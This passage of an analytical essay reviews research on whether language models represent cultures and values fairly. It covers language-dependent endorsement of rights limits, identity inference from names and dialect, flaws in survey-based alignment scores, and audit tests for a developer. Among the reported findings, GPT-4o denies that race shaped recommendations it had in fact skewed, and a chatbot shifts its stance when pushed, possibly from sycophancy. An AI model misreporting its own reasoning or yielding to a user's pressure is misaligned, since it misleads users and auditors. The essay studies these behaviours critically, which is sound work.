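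Some of the judgements are debatable. Grok and Gemini failed a question because they would allow the detention of someone who had made credible public death threats but had not yet been violent. Raad and colleagues say that Article 9 explicitly forbids detention for expected conduct, but the article forbids "arbitrary" detention, and many democracies treat a credible death threat as a crime in itself. The minimum also depends a good deal on who applies it. Asked to judge the answers the researchers had found borderline, GPT-4o-mini rejected 62%, while Fanar, a Qatari model, accepted 91%.

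How readily a model endorses limits on human rights may also depend on the language of the prompt. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. They scored the replies from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most models scored noticeably higher in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the widest range, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Telling a model to defend government authority also raised its scores.

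Some restrictions on rights are justified, so a high score isn't always a mistake. But a model that applies one standard should give the same scenario the same score in every language. Machine translation may explain some of the differences between languages, and the models are no longer current. A developer in Country A could run the same check by asking the woman's question in the official language and in her minority language.

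### Manners and neutral descriptions

Adapting only manners and examples avoids many disputes, and OpenAI's consumer rules on localization work in much this way. But changing the tone can also change the advice, as when the assistant softens "your parents can't legally stop you" into "it is always best to have your parents' blessing". Many of the woman's questions are also about neither manners nor rights, such as how much her mother's grief should count. On those questions, an assistant without local values will use its default ones.

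A neutral description of different views often serves users well, but it fails when one of those views is indefensible. A woman who asks whether her husband may hit her needs a plain no. Telling her that opinions differ would be true but harmful. The developer therefore has to decide which questions should get a firm answer instead of a neutral description.

### Sorting questions by consensus

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, built a test around that decision. It has 4,750 pairs of questions and answers in 14 languages, on topics such as migration, religion and gender equality. Native speakers judged each pair in two stages:

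1. They decided whether the issue was global or regional, and whether it was a matter of "consensus" or "pluralism".
2. On a consensus issue, the answer had to take the recognised side and make no excuses for misconduct. On a pluralism issue, it had to respect local law and sensitivities, stay neutral and cover at least two mainstream views. They also checked each sentence for faults such as invented facts and insults, and a single fault made the whole answer unacceptable.

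Two human annotators judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Five AI models then rechecked the accepted answers, and the annotators reviewed again any that at least four models flagged.

Ten recent models then judged the same answers. With only a short definition of what counts as appropriate, they agreed with the human verdict 69% to 76% of the time. With the full checklist, they agreed 74% to 83% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. The published figures imply that about 65% of the answers were unacceptable, so a program could score about 65% by rejecting every answer. With the checklist, GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the unacceptable answers but approved only 37% of the acceptable ones. Six of the ten models did worst on gender equality and human rights.

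Some of the mistakes are directly relevant to the case of the woman in Country A. One Urdu question asked whether the system would improve if women were removed from jobs. The annotators accepted an answer that rejected the idea and defended women's right to work, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed it for leaving out conservative religious arguments. The model also penalised answers that supported women's right to consent to marriage for not discussing the role of a male guardian in Islamic law. GPT-5.4 made similar mistakes in Spanish, where it required answers about reproductive rights and gender equality to include opposing views.

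Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to models that mistake consensus for pluralism. Their instructions share the blame. They list basic human rights as an example of global consensus, and changing views on gender roles as an example of global pluralism. A question about women's jobs fits both. The Spanish cases show another problem, since the annotators treated reproductive rights as settled in Spain, where the law protects them but some people still oppose abortion. (The experiment also tested how models judge other people's answers, not what they would tell someone who asked for advice.)

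The instructions list local laws in force as a regional consensus, which raises the reformer's problem again. Suppose Country A's law did require a father's signature before his adult daughter could marry. An annotator who treated that law as the consensus would expect the assistant to uphold it, and could fail an answer that sided with women who wanted to repeal it. The instructions also list human rights as a global consensus, but give no rule for which should prevail. Instead of upholding the law, the assistant could tell the woman what it requires, that it conflicts with Article 16, and that other women in her country are trying to change it.

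## Guessing a user's culture from language, location or name

To tell the woman in Country A what the marriage law requires, the assistant has to know which country she is in. If she hasn't said, it may still have proxy signals, which are facts such as a person's language, location or name that a system uses to guess their culture. Surveys describe groups, so a developer who wants a chatbot to use survey data has to decide which group each user belongs to.

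Proxy signals come from three places:

- **The conversation** contains her language and dialect, and perhaps a currency, a festival or a dish that she mentions.
- **The account** may hold her name, her phone number's country code and a rough location from her internet address.
- **Stored memory** consists of notes that some assistants keep from earlier chats, for example that she is a nurse or once asked for a recipe for a religious holiday.

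A developer can write a rule that uses a signal such as location. For example, if an account is in Country A, the system adds a line saying so to the model's hidden instructions. Other people can inspect and change such a rule. But a model can also connect a signal with a culture without any rule, because its training texts link certain names, foods and phrases with certain places.

Such connections may not show in a model's answers. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small Gemma model write introductions to research articles as British or Chinese academics. A simple classifier identified the nationality from the model's internal activity with 97% accuracy, but the finished texts showed no significant differences on the features the researchers measured. The prompts stated the nationality, so the model didn't have to guess it.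 Even so, someone who audits a model only by reading its answers could miss such connections.

### Guessing a dialect, a law or a belief

If the woman writes in a regional dialect, the assistant can see that from her message and reply in the same dialect. If it gets the dialect wrong, she will notice at once. Her location determines which marriage law applies, whatever she thinks of that law, and she can easily confirm where she lives. Her beliefs about obedience are much harder to guess, because neither her dialect nor her location determines them. A wrong guess may also look like ordinary advice, so she may not realise there is anything to correct.

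Suppose the assistant knows only that a user writes in Country A's official language. Of the people who use it in that language, 60% live in Country A, 25% in Country B and 15% elsewhere. The obedience view has the support of 70% of the users in Country A, 40% of those in Country B (more than the 30% in that country as a whole) and 30% of the rest. The share of all these users who hold the view is

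0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.42 + 0.10 + 0.045 = 0.565

An assistant that assumes everyone who writes in the language favours obedience is therefore wrong about 43.5% of them, compared with the 30% you would expect from Country A's survey. If it also assumes they all live in Country A, it quotes the wrong marriage law to 40%. Once it learns that a user is in Country A, it can almost always quote the right law, but the chance that its guess about obedience is right rises only from 56.5% to 70%.

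Even 70% is too high for the people who ask this particular question. Suppose that 1% of the adults in Country A who favour obedience ask an assistant about defying their parents, and 5% of those who reject it do. In a group of 10,000 adults:

1. 7,000 favour obedience, and 1% of them ask, which is 70 people.
2. 3,000 reject it, and 5% of them ask, which is 150 people.
3. Of the 220 people who ask, 70 favour obedience, or about 32%.

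The national majority, who favour obedience, are a minority among those who ask. This happens whenever people who reject obedience are more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to ask as people who favour it. If the assistant knew only the user's language, and the same rates applied everywhere, the share favouring obedience would fall from 56.5% to about 21%.

A user's question is evidence about her views, and it can easily outweigh her nationality. Some questions suggest support for obedience instead. A father who asks how to make his daughter listen, for example, probably favours it more than most people do. But a developer shouldn't simply reverse the guess, because an assistant that assumed everyone who asked about defying their parents rejected obedience would still be wrong about 32% of them. Some of those users may want help accepting their parents' decision. The rates in this example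 are also invented, and a company would struggle to measure the real ones because it would need to know the beliefs of people who never ask.

### What models infer from names and hobbies

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested whether a name alone changes a model's answers. They added 900 names from 30 countries to everyday requests for suggestions. The models often assumed that users belonged to the culture their names suggested. When several countries shared a name, the models tended to tie it to one of them, which Pawar and colleagues describe as flattening people's identities. Their study treats each country as one culture, so it can't show whether a model would recognise a minority within a country.

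A name is weak evidence of a user's culture. People rarely choose their own name, and they usually keep it when they migrate or lose their faith. They may not know that the assistant has their name, since it can come from stored memory or from a CV they asked the assistant to check.

Asking the model whether it made such a guess doesn't help much. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked chatbots about 120,000 times to recommend American universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it, and some gave no clue. Even a hint, such as a mention of a charity that mainly serves Black communities, moved the recommendations towards places where more people of that race lived or studied. The researchers then asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. When GPT-4o answered no to Black users,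 the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% when users gave no clue.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for the same kind of guess in three small open-weight models. They built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user says hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or social class, and then asks for advice about six things, such as a favourite food or a hobby. In some conversations, these things matched a stereotype of a group. They trained classifiers to detect a model's assumptions about the user from its internal activity, and also asked the model questions.

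After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the classifier found that Gemma 2 inferred that the user was Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. But when the user asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. The inference showed up in responses to less direct requests. When one such user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

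Users who stated their identity at the start got better results, but this didn't always override stereotypes. When white users talked about things associated with another race, the classifier found that race in Gemma's internal activity more often than the one they had stated. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely fixed this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity. They had much less success making the model assume nothing about users who hadn't stated an identity. Its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The models are old, and the study didn't cover nationality, but it suggests that developers can correct a wrong guess more easily than they can prevent one.

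Models also don't simply identify a user's group and then apply that group's profile. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, chosen so that the right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement, and recorded how each signal changed the answers.

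The kind of signal mattered more than the race it was meant to convey. The changes for Black and White users were almost identical when the kind of signal was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but the changes from different signals for the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users and others for White users. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of signal across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. The signals had broadly similar effects but differed enough to change conclusions about bias.

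Tonneau and colleagues found that the effect of dialect differed most from the effects of the other signals. This matters to the developer in Country A because a model that detects the woman's dialect may change its advice as well as its wording, and a test that uses only names wouldn't reveal this.

### Whether a language brings its speakers' values with it

An assistant can ignore a user's name, but it has to reply in some language. Developers might hope that a model replying in Danish will express roughly Danish values. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this idea with six models from Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4o. They asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic from the World Values Survey, without naming a country. They then compared how popular each view was among the imaginary people and among real people.

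The best scores were about 0.4, where 1 means that the model ranked the views by popularity exactly as the real population did. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion. Three did so in Danish and none in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch should have been easy cases, because most speakers of each live in one country.

Being better at a language didn't reliably bring models closer to local opinion either. Google's Gemma models came closer in all four languages as their scores on language tests rose. OpenAI's models did so only in English, and in Dutch they moved further away. Rystrøm and colleagues later added a third family of models, OLMo, and the published version of their study found no consistent pattern. Part of the problem was noise, since the answers of the models' simulated respondents varied much more from one wording to the next than real populations'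 answers did between samples. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, since translating the questions moved three of the four models they tested slightly further from local answers.

The language a model answers in does affect its advice, though differently from a label such as "native speaker". In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions about family, friends, partners and colleagues from an online forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 languages, the models answered either in that language or in English "as a native speaker" of it. Won and Hu then translated the native-language answers into English and compared them with the answers written in English.

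The native-speaker answers used friendlier words but were less concrete and less attentive to other people's feelings. When the models had to choose a course of action, the native-speaker prompt led them to recommend confrontation more often, and indirect approaches such as mediation or compromise less often. For a question about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 chose an indirect approach when asked in Korean, but confrontation when given the native-speaker prompt for Korean.

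Won and Hu warn that these findings describe how models behave, and they didn't check which version real speakers would prefer. But if a developer in Country A detects the woman's language and tells the model to answer like a local, the model may give her different advice about her father. If the developer only wants her to understand the answer, replying in her language is enough.

### When ignoring the context is dangerous

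Refusing to guess can also hurt people. Suppose the woman asks how to leave home safely, and the assistant tells her to go to the police, as it might tell someone in Finland. If police in her district return unmarried women to their families, this advice is dangerous. A gay man who asks where to meet men needs to know whether the country he is in could imprison him for it.

In these cases, even a weak guess is worth using, because one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the system estimates a 20% chance that the man is in such a country, and a missing warning would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary one. Leaving out the warning has an expected harm of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, while including it has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The assistant can make the warning conditional ("if you are in a country where this is illegal..."), so it doesn't have to claim to know where he is.

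The same reasoning doesn't justify guessing the woman's values, since telling her to obey doesn't protect her from anything comparable. It also supports adding information rather than removing it. An assistant that hid contraception advice from users with certain names would be acting on a guess and making the decision for them.

In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026) propose a general way to make such decisions. The usual approach, bias mitigation, measures differences between groups in a model's output and tries to reduce them. They argue that this encourages models to treat everyone as a generic individual, which can itself be harmful. For example, because clinicians have long overlooked autism in girls, a system that ignores gender may miss it too. Their alternative, bias negotiation, has a model work out in each case whether identity matters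 and how to use it.

The model first considers the features of the case. These include who is affected, who has power over whom, how good the evidence is and what the user wants. It also compares "harm by omission", which comes from ignoring identity, with "harm by invocation", which comes from bringing it up. Relevance is probably the most important feature, and in many tasks, such as writing computer code, identity has none. The model then chooses among several moves, and may combine them:

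- **Ask** for missing information.
- **Bracket** identity, which means setting it aside and explaining why.
- **Hedge** by describing tendencies and the variation within a group.
- **Add context** about institutions or discrimination.
- **Revise** the answer when the user objects.

The assistant can also weigh competing values openly, refer the user to an expert or refuse. For the woman in Country A, it might ask where she lives, set aside the national view of obedience, and explain what the police there tend to do.

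Dunivin and colleagues argue that asking the user isn't always enough. The people whose identities matter may be absent, as the woman's parents are, and users can be wrong about identity, including their own. Users may also not know which facts matter. A woman who has just moved to the capital might not think to mention that she is still registered in her home district, even if a court there would hear her case.

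There is little evidence that models can do this. In November 2024, Dunivin and colleagues interviewed five chatbots about identity and found that they used many good approaches, but inconsistently. Claude 3 Opus first said that it shouldn't focus on people's group affiliations, then accepted that gender could be useful context after the interviewer pushed back. This may show good judgement, or only a tendency to agree with the user.

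The researchers also had GPT-4o guess the gender of people who had written angry reviews of doctors. Telling it to consider emotion and style raised its accuracy from 53% to 62%, but it still labelled 62% of the men as women. The researchers had inferred the reviewers' gender from first names, so the answers they scored the model against were guesses too. They present the result as evidence that the model has some cultural knowledge, which is fair, but a guess that is wrong 38% of the time is too unreliable to base advice on. Their framework also requires someone to choose an explicit moral position for deciding which trade-offs are acceptable.

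### Defaults, questions and settings

A developer who doesn't want the assistant to guess people's values silently has four main alternatives.

| Approach | What the system must learn about the user | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | Nothing | It suits some people much better than others |
| Ask during the conversation | Whatever the question covers | Takes time, and she may not want her answer on record |
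| Let users set preferences | A profile that it keeps | Many people won't fill it in, and others may see it |
| Present several views | Nothing | Longer answers that may seem evasive |

Using the same default for every user protects privacy best, but it isn't neutral. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed all clues to users' race, the chatbots' recommendations resembled those they gave to White users. Everyone else had to reveal more about themselves to get equally well-matched results. If the default in Country A suited foreigners or the national majority, other people would similarly have to explain their background in every conversation.

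Asking gives better evidence than a name, but people soon tire of questions, and "What is your religion?" may sound like an accusation from a company they don't trust. The assistant can limit its questions to those whose answers would change its advice, and ask about needs instead of identities. One chatbot that Dunivin and colleagues interviewed suggested asking whether to leave out any ingredients before giving a recipe, which doesn't require anyone to name a faith. Similarly, the assistant can ask the woman what she most wants to protect, such as her relationship with her mother or her freedom to choose, without asking whether she believes in obedience.

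Saved preferences spare her from answering the same question twice. But they can go out of date, and a line such as "doesn't accept her parents' authority" could get her into trouble on a shared phone. Stored memory carries the same risk even if she never writes down a preference. When Kantharuban and colleagues wrote in 2024, ChatGPT's memory was on by default and selected what to save automatically. A preference also works only if the model follows it, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotypes could outweigh what users had said about themselves.

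By presenting several views, the assistant can help both the 32% who favour obedience and the 68% who don't, without working out which group the user belongs to. But the user may have wanted a recommendation, and someone who has to leave the house tonight needs a phone number before a range of views.

The approaches work well together. The assistant could use the account's location to find the marriage law and begin with "I'm assuming you live in Country A", so the user can correct the guess that matters most to the legal answer. It could then describe the views people there hold and ask one question about what she wants.

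Kantharuban et al. and Neplenbroek et al. both argue that users should know when a system has inferred their identity and be able to control how it uses the guess. Since a model's account of its own guesses is unreliable, the developer would have to provide this information. It could show the woman which account details and saved notes the model receives, and let her delete them or turn them off. The model could still make inferences from her question, which she can't withhold if she wants an answer.

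## Testing whether a model represents the culture it is said to represent

Suppose the hospital where the woman works wants to give its nurses the assistant, and the developer claims in a brochure that it is "82% aligned with Country A". The developer asked the model survey questions and averaged how closely its answers matched the country's. The hospital can't tell from this number whether the answers would change if the questions were reworded, how closely the model matches the country on questions about marriage, or which nurses' views it matches.

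### Three assumptions behind a score

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that such scores rely on:

- **Stability**: a cultural leaning belongs to the model and doesn't depend on the format of the test.
- **Extrapolability**: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
- **Steerability**: a prompt can reliably make a model take on a particular culture's outlook.

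The researchers tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test stability, they took 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys, with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

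They also looked for preferences that the models revealed indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 600 pairs of letters, 100 for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied the task in four ways. (The sizes in different rows aren't directly comparable.)

| Change to the task | Dimensions with a significant shift, of 6 | Smallest shift | Largest shift |
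|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two letters, or rate each alone | 3 | 0.025 | 0.168 |
| Offer 4, 5 or 6 answer options | 5 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Judge as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 | 0.064 | 0.367 |
| Give reasons before the rating | 3 | 0.015 | 0.770 |

Some of these changes are substantive. A career coach might reasonably read a letter differently from a hiring manager, and people also change their ratings when they have to justify them. The results show that a score from a single format is unreliable, but they can't show that models are less stable than people, because Khan and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks.

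To test extrapolability, the researchers had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of 13 countries. They sorted all 65 countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then repeated this with every smaller set of dimensions. Clusters based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension clusters little better than chance. With most of the dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical, though some of that rise is automatic because larger sets share more dimensions with the full set. Human answers showed much the same pattern, so the problem is partly that a country's position on one dimension is a poor guide to its position on the others. A study like *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, which uses a single question about God, therefore can't support a claim about a country's values in general.

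The models failed most clearly on steerability. When they answered the 180 questions as typical people from each of the 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A ratio above 1 means that people from another country would, on average, have been a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing someone from that country. The ratio was still 1.94 after a program searched for a better prompt, using real answers as examples.

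The ratio may exaggerate the failure because it seems to compare whole-number answers with national averages. If one country averages 2.4 on a four-point question and another averages 2.6, a model that must pick a whole number misses the first by at least 0.4, twice the gap between the countries. Newer models also do better at a different task, predicting how a population's answers will divide. Those that Daryani and colleagues tested did this fairly accurately.

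Khan and colleagues ended with an example of how a test can create the preference it measures. Earlier research had made GPT-4o choose whose lives to save, and concluded that it values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues gave it similar choices for 11 countries. It favoured some countries when there was no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time that option was available. It may have learned that this answer sounds fair, so the neutral option doesn't necessarily reveal its values either. But a test that offers only "she should obey" and "she should choose" could also record the assistant as taking a side that it never takes in conversation.

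They conclude that narrow tests can't support broad claims about a model's culture, but they don't call survey tests worthless. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before testing and have other people try to disprove the results.

### A good match with the wrong pattern

The way a model generates its answers can also change whether it appears to represent a culture. Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents by taking the average squared gap between their answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, it was only 0.022 from Americans, about as close as Western countries are to one another. When the software always took the most probable next word instead, the gap rose to 0.188, more than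 twice the 0.069 gap between Germany and Iran.

In the setup that gave the best average match, the Mistral model's answers were still more tightly linked to one another than people's are. People's opinions tend to go together, so someone who wants religion to have a stronger role in society may also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much these links differ between populations. Pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95, while the model in that setup differed from Americans by 1.62. An assistant with this fault might assume that a nurse who prays every day also wants her father to choose her husband.

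### Stereotypes and the audit of advice

A model can respond to a country's name with a stereotype. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) looked for this in models' advice instead of their survey answers. He or she presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten dilemmas, including one about an arranged marriage, from imaginary users in ten countries. The prompts varied in language and in whether the user named the country, and the models gave 840 responses. Two other models scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit subtracted a figure for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey (WVS).

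On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist, by 0.43 points, and Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models reflect an outdated picture of the Japanese as group-minded.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Advice to Japanese users averaged between 3.50 and 3.90, on the individualist side of the scale and close to the advice for Chinese users. It counts as too collectivist only because the survey figures for Japan are so high, including 5.00 out of 5 for both marriage dilemmas. According to the audit, those two figures come from a question about divorce, but Wedgwood and colleagues, who used the same wave of the survey, list that question number under traditional authority. Several other question numbers have similar mismatches.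 A national average can reach exactly 5.00 only if everyone gives the most extreme answer, so the figures probably show how countries rank against one another.

When users wrote in Japanese, adding that they were from Japan lowered the average score from 3.90 to 3.63, a smaller finding that doesn't depend on those figures. Tao and colleagues' result for Finland is better evidence that a model can exaggerate a culture, because naming the country moved the model's answers far from those of real Finns.

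The audit also counts any distance from the national figure as error, which is the assumption in dispute. In one dilemma, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and the family objects to the therapy a doctor recommended. Nigeria's figure for this dilemma is 1.09, which comes from a question about religion. If a model told a Nigerian user to see the therapist and its answer scored 4, the audit would record an error of 2.91. The audit would likewise count it as an error if the assistant told the woman in Country A that the decision is hers. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the audit doesn't measure what users in these countries want.

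### The same average without the minority

A model can match a country's average answer and still leave out everyone who disagrees with it. Suppose people in Country A answer a question about marriage on a scale from 1 (the daughter chooses) to 5 (she must obey), and two models answer it 100 times each.

| Answer | People | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 0% |
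| 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 35% | 0% |
| **Average** | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| **Favour the daughter's choice (1 or 2)** | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| **Spread (standard deviation)** | 1.56 | 1.46 | 0.49 |

Both models get a perfect score for matching people's average answer. But Model Y's answers never favor the daughter, and they have only 31% of the spread in people's answers.

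Many real models resemble Model Y. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of WVS respondents in 12 countries and had them guess each person's answers to six questions. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other answers from the survey, was right 57.9% of the time but kept only half of the spread in people's answers. It kept 70% to 87% of the spread in five Western countries and 11% in Nigeria. Guessing the most common answer in each person's country would have been right 63.2% of the time, so a model can score higher on accuracy by ignoring minority answers.

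A model that makes one best guess about each person inevitably loses some of the spread, because a short description doesn't fully determine what someone thinks. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would keep about 31% of the spread on average, but the model fell below that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. Ordinary training was partly responsible. Llama 3.1 had slightly too much spread (122%) before it was trained to follow instructions, and the first stage of one such training process cut this to 59%.

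Training on survey answers can make the problem worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, such training raised six small models' match with people by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But a measure of how much answers differ between countries fell below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people chose "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always chose "not very much", a safe answer because it is close to most of the other options. For one description of a Nigerian, a Qwen model's match fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Using consensus analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor also found that models overstate how much people agree, especially about religion.

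How much a model's answers should vary depends on its use. Asked whether wife-beating is justifiable, Ziaei's most accurate model answered "never" on behalf of all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale. That makes the model a poor tool for studying Kenyan opinion, but "never" is the right answer to give a Kenyan woman. An assistant that always describes both sides of the marriage question would also give answers that don't vary, yet it would leave nobody out. A pollster should therefore look for the minority's view across many answers, while the hospital should check that each answer includes it.

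### Questions the model has seen before

A model may also do well because the questionnaire was in its training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires, including a 40-question version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. When they hid the key word in a question, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time and the average model 39%. They also asked models to pick the answer that would produce a particular score. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random choices would miss by about 1.7 or more.

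A good reader can often work out what a question measures without having seen it before, so not all of this is memory. The study didn't test whether memory changes a model's ordinary answers, and it didn't cover the WVS. But the WVS's questions and results are public, so a model may have been trained on Country A's published figures. It could then reproduce them in a test and still advise the woman as it would advise someone in Finland.

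### Large differences and small ones

Wedgwood and colleagues found that models handle large contrasts between countries better than small ones. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, its answers moved closer to the real ones by an average of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain. Countries close to a model's default answers leave less room for improvement, but Qwen3-235B got worse on all three.

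Performance also varied by topic. All four models were best at adjusting to how religious a country is and did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust and exaggerated India's. It also predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less optimistic than average. A model could therefore recognise that Country A is more religious than Finland but be unable to distinguish Country A from its neighbour, Country C.

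A score can also leave out the questions a model refuses to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest average gain when predicting, 0.075, but gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions. GPT-5.4 gained almost as much and answered 97%. If a model refuses the questions on which a country is most divided, its score covers only the easier ones.

### What imperfect tests can still show

Defenders of these tests can reply that a crude test can still detect a large gap. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as average people from 20 countries, in 20 languages. They divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. A ratio of 1 means the models did no better than always giving the global average. The United States scored 1.99, Germany came next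 with 1.13, and Bangladesh was last with 0.59. Fifteen countries scored below 1.

If the match were judged by the simple distance between the models' answers and people's answers, India would have been the best match. But this is only because Indians' answers happen to lie near the global average, and the models' answers tended to fall there for every country. Someone marketing the models could present this coincidence as a success.

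The test format probably doesn't explain why models match the United States most closely. Models developed in China also matched the United States better than they matched China, and Tao and colleagues found a Western default with different questions. The studies agree less on which Western countries the models resemble. When Abels and colleagues asked for a "typical person", they found models among the Catholic European countries rather than the Protestant and English-speaking ones.

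Researchers can also avoid answer formats by looking inside a model. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries inside models with the distances between those countries in the WVS. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. So the models contain information about cultural differences, though this doesn't show that they use it when they give advice.

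All this supports the claim that models fit Americans much better than Bangladeshis, but it gives far less support to a brochure's claim that one assistant scores 82% and a rival 79%.

### Tests a credible claim should pass

Before it relies on the 82%, the hospital could ask the developer for the results of these tests:

1. **A plan published in advance.** It should name the group, the questions, the passing score and whether the target is an average, a distribution or a range. It should also explain why the human answers are comparable.
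2. **Changes of format.** Testers should reverse the options, add "it depends", ask for reasons and sample dozens of answers. The developer should report the worst result as well as the average.
3. **Simple rivals.** The model should beat a copy of Country C's answers, the global average and, where the target is a distribution, the country's most common answer.
4. **New questions.** Some should cover topics that the developer didn't train on, and some should come from surveys published after the model's training ended.
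5. **Refusals.** The developer should report how many questions the model declined and on which topics.
6. **Results for subgroups.** These should include young women, speakers of the minority language and people who reject the majority's view, with the worst-served group named. A random sample of about 100 people from each group gives a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.
7. **An attempt to break the result.** Outsiders should look for wordings that make the model fall back on a stereotype or contradict its earlier answers.
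8. **Open-ended advice.** Nurses should write questions in their own words and languages, and testers should continue each conversation for several turns. One panel of people who favour obedience and another of people who reject it should then judge the same answers, without knowing which model wrote them. They should check whether the assistant gets the law right, describes their side fairly and avoids assuming what the user believes. The developer should report the two panels' verdicts separately, because a single average could hide an assistant that only one side finds acceptable.
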